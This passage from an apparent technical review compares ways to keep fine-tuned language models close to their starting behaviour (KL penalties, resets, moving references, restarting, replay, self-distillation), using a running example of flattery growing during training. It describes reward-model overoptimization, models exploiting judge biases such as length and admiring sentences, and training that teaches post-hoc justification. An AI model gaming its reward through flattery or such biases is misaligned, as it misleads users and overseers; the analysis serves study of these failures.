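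When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the true reward level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. At a given distance, the penalized model got a higher score from the imperfect reward model but no more true reward, so more of its score came from the reward model's errors. If those errors include rewarding flattery, the penalty could direct more of the permitted movement into flattery. They switched the penalty off in all their other experiments but warned that their finding might depend on the training settings.

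They also caution that well-targeted changes can alter behavior a lot within a small KL budget. Their formula for the divergence caused by picking the best of *n* answers, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, gives 0.64 nats for the four candidates in the running example. The worst-case rise in flattery, from 1% to 3.9%, accounts for 0.025 nats of that.

DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences. Gao and colleagues' formula fits the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. A length penalty did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Models with a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit might therefore favor simple biases, because a model with little room to change takes the easiest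 route to a better score. Flattery could be one of these biases if a single admiring sentence is enough to raise the judge's score.

The location of the peak depends on the reward model and the data used to train it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the reward model as given, without examining how large a divergence its preference data can justify. A developer therefore cannot simply copy a KL budget from someone else's experiment.

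### Resetting the model or moving the reference

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, left the reward almost unchanged and periodically reset the model. Their method keeps a moving average of the model's weights during reinforcement learning. At set intervals, it replaces the model with this average, then replaces the average with the initial model.

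The first test used two small translation models, one translating French into English and the other translating that English into German. Training rewarded only the final German, so the English in between could deteriorate. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Training | French to German (the task) | French to English (the old skill) |
|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
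| No protection | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Original training data mixed in | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty did not reduce the task gain, but it prevented less than a fifth of the deterioration. Mixing in the original data prevented more than four fifths but reduced the task gain by about 40%. The penalty's reference was a separate model of English text, not the original translator. The penalty could therefore discourage odd English but not fluent English that mistranslated the French, so the comparison understates what a penalty toward the original model might do.

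A larger test used a reward model based on votes from the website StackExchange to train LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a KL penalty, the model's success rate on the programming test HumanEval fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset, it stayed at 11.0%, and the reward was at least as high. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is about five problems. Noukhovitch's group acknowledges that it judged success with the same kind of reward model that training optimized, which can hide overoptimization.

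Trust-region DPO updates the reference model during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) trained on a fixed set of preferences and either blended the current model into the reference at every step or replaced the reference at intervals. They started from a Llama-3-8B model with basic instruction training and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4-Turbo's and the win rate is corrected for length. The model trained with ordinary DPO won 18.2% of comparisons, a figure taken from another group's paper whose setup they replicated. Replacing the reference every 32 steps raised this to 27.7%. For Meta's instruction-tuned version, the gain was much smaller, from 40.3% to 42.8%, and on the harder Arena-Hard test the same change made almost no difference (32.6% against 32.4%).

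In the idealized theory, a moving reference has the same effect as a weaker penalty, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found a difference in practice. They varied the penalty strength in a 2.8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 rate its answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. When the trained model stayed close to the original, fixed and moving references gave similar quality. When it moved farther away, quality began to fall with a fixed reference but kept rising to a higher peak with a moving one.

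The proposed explanation is that DPO's loss flattens once the model separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which makes it hard for further training to reverse any earlier shift in probability toward answers outside the dataset. Resetting the reference makes the loss steep again. However, the better scores came with a larger total change from the original model, so any trait that the preference data favor could also have grown more.

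### Restarting from the base model

Self-training methods for reasoning often restart from the original weights in every round. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote a step-by-step explanation for each question. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the explanations that led to the correct answer, then repeated the process with the new model writing the explanations. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to give answers directly.

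Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, but their main experiments did not compare this with continued training, so the effect of restarting is unclear. Every round's prompts contained the same few worked examples, and also including them in the fine-tuning data raised accuracy from 60.9% to 68.8% in the basic version of the method. The researchers also observed that using the examples during generation greatly reduced drift in the style of the explanations.

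The filter checks only the final answer, and guessing gets a fifth of the five-choice questions right, so some bad explanations pass. In another step, the researchers gave the model the correct answer to questions it had missed, asked for an explanation and then removed the hint from the training example. Adding this step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. It also trains the model to justify a known answer as if its reasoning had produced that answer, a tendency that accuracy scores do not measure.

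Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing and found that restarting gave the better transfer to other tasks described earlier, though the two versions may also have differed in their data. Restarting did not prevent overfitting within the task. On the programming benchmark APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. Later rounds lowered the scores on both APPS and HumanEval, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. APPS has only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as the mathematics set, and each round reused them.

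Singh and colleagues' experiments also give an estimate of how much capability is lost by limiting the number of rounds, as Roe and colleagues suggest for DPO. On the MATH benchmark, PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, a total gain of about 6.3 points. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, which gives up about a quarter of that gain. Singh and colleagues did not repeat the runs, and their results for different dataset sizes suggest noticeable random variation.

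On 23 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, the fine-tuned models showed no major losses in capability, and the one trained on mathematics improved when it reasoned step by step. These tests measure skills, so they don't show whether restarting also preserved the models' dispositions.

### Human answers as a target, and replayed preferences

A developer can also build the original human data into the training objective. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces SPIN, which trains a model to distinguish human answers from those of its own previous version. The human answers stay fixed, and training converges only when the model's distribution matches that of the human data. The paper acknowledges that this "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance.

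The same end point would fix every trait at its human rate. If the previous model supplies both the rejected answers and the reference for a DPO loss, each round of complete training multiplies the remaining log-odds gap between the model and the human data by 1 − 1/β. If the model flatters in 4% of answers, the human data in 1%, and β is 2, flattery falls to 2.0% after one round and 1.4% after two. If β is below 0.5, each round overshoots by more than the gap it was correcting, although real rounds usually stop well short of complete training. SPIN's pull toward the human data therefore limits both flattery and skill. STaR and the method of Singh and colleagues can in principle exceed the human solutions because they judge success by checking the answer, but nothing pulls their traits back to the human rate.

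Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used a looser anchor in a method called DICE. It starts from a model that has already had a round of DPO on human preferences. In each later round, the latest model becomes the reference and writes 16 answers to each prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a new preference pair. The score is β times the log-ratio between the latest model and the one before it, so it favors answers that the last round made more likely.

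If a round optimized this score exactly, with a KL penalty of the same strength, it would repeat the previous round's shift in log-odds. For example, if the first round raised flattery from 1% to 2%, the next two would raise it to 4.0% and 7.7%. To limit such problems, DICE replays human preference pairs from the first round. It also penalizes length, because winners under the uncorrected score were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers.

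The table shows the first round for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. Zephyr's win rate was 12.7% before this round.

| Replayed human pairs | Length penalty | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| None | Tuned | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| None | Twice the tuned value | 14.4% | 876 |
| Half | None | 15.9% | 2,600 |
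| Half | Tuned | 19.0% | 1,848 |
| Half | Twice the tuned value | 14.9% | 1,185 |

Answer length is a behavioral bias, so this is one of the few capability experiments that also measures a trait. Replay alone did not shorten the answers, even though it supplied half of the training data and the human pairs were nearly balanced in length. This agrees with Hahm and colleagues' finding that diluting biased preference pairs gives little protection. A direct length penalty did shorten the answers, and adding replay shortened them further. The penalty works only because the developer knows about the bias and can measure it, and doubling it eliminated most of the gain in win rate.

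Replay did not reduce capability here. It added 2.6 points to the win rate without the length penalty, but only 0.1 with the tuned penalty. Of the five replay shares that Chen and colleagues tried with Zephyr over two rounds, one half gave the best result. Training only on the original pairs gave the worst, and a second round of it lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0%, well below where it had started. The same training slightly improved a Llama-3 model. Using only the original data can therefore damage a model too, probably through overfitting. In two rounds, the full method raised the win rate to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama-3, but Chen and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds.

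### Reinforcement learning without an explicit penalty

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify, and they often drop the penalty toward a reference model. One plausible reason is that a reliable check narrows the gap between score and true reward, so the late decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured is a smaller danger. The penalty can still reduce capability, and the strongest one in Kaczér and colleagues' GSM8K runs left the model less accurate than before training.

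Without this penalty, PPO still limits how far the model can move from a recent version of itself in each update. Gao and colleagues found that this limit made the distance from the initial model grow much more slowly and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. But like a moving reference, the limit does not cap the total change.

Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning already favors solutions close to the base model in KL divergence. It trains on the model's own answers, so updates mostly reweight behavior the model already shows, whereas supervised training can pull the model toward text it would hardly ever write. If they are right, developers can often drop the penalty without much forgetting. As the running example shows, though, a rare trait can still grow when the divergence is small.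 Staying close to the base model may also limit learning. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reinforcement learning can favor likely solution paths and suppress rare but useful ones.

Self-distillation fine-tuning aims to give the same protection without a reward function. The model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher copy of itself that also sees an expert's demonstration. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method gave higher accuracy on new tasks than supervised fine-tuning, with substantially less forgetting. One model also learned several skills in sequence without losing earlier ones. If these results hold widely, staying close to earlier behavior does not have to slow the learning of new skills.

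A related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), gives the teacher feedback such as error messages. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming problems and tested it on instruction following, open-ended questions and general knowledge. SDPO gave a better trade-off between learning the new skill and forgetting than GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. A model fine-tuned on successful answers from the initial teacher learned less and forgot more. That baseline resembles a round of supervised self-training, in which a model learns from answers that another model or an earlier version of itself has already written.

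*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking, with more forgetting under SDPO than under GRPO across a sequence of training tasks, and sometimes collapse. The paper links these failures to greater drift in the weights and answers, and to a self-reinforcing loop that amplified "high-frequency artifacts", in which the teacher picks up the student's quirks and teaches them back. The finding concerns text artifacts rather than dispositions, but the developer of a flattering assistant would fear the same kind of growth. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also describes near-seamless continual learning as a claimed benefit of these methods and discusses ways they fail. Training on the model's own answers is evidently not enough by itself, and the teacher also has to stay stable.

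### Slower learning, lower ceilings and extra resources

Slower learning is the drawback that researchers have measured most directly. Noukhovitch's group trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews in a positive tone and varied the KL penalty. Larger penalties gave a better balance between reward and drift, but the model learned more slowly. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, saw no better balance at any penalty strength, but they measured a separate true reward, while the film-review experiment measured the optimized reward itself and the model's perplexity on real reviews. A penalty can preserve a model's general command of language without making its reward-seeking any more accurate. Resets also caused a small setback. In the translation test, the task score dropped after a reset and took up to 5,000 of the 50,000 updates to recover.

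Lower ceilings on the quality a model can reach are harder to establish. Noukhovitch and colleagues note that developers usually stop training before drift becomes catastrophic, so the end point of a comparison is somewhat arbitrary. The 1-point loss from mixed-in data in the translation test might have disappeared with more training steps. A KL penalty completely blocked learning on Kaczér and colleagues' operator-swap task, which looks more like a ceiling, but they ran only one pass over the data. The trust-region results come closest to measuring a ceiling because they compare the best quality reached across a range of penalty strengths. SPIN's ceiling is derived mathematically, and a model could reach other limits long before that one.

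The extra data and computation needed depend on the method. A KL penalty requires the reference model's probabilities for every training answer, which means running a second model or storing its outputs. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that replay may need past data that are no longer available. Noukhovitch and colleagues note that mixing in pretraining data requires more resources as models grow.

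Restarting takes extra computation because each round repeats the training that the previous round's model received. STaR's published schedule began with 40 training steps and added 20% per round, so the thirtieth round took 7,912 steps. Zelikman and colleagues then capped the number to keep training on school mathematics manageable. The thirty rounds add up to about 47,000 steps, roughly six times the number used to train the last model. Continuing from the previous model each round could in principle retain the training from all of those steps, but it would also retain any traits they had taught.

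Keeping human text in the training data can offset some of the capability loss it causes. When Wang, Cai and colleagues repeatedly trained models on news, MMLU scores fell with generated text but not with human text. A developer who compares a mixed dataset with a purely generated one after a single round would miss this benefit.
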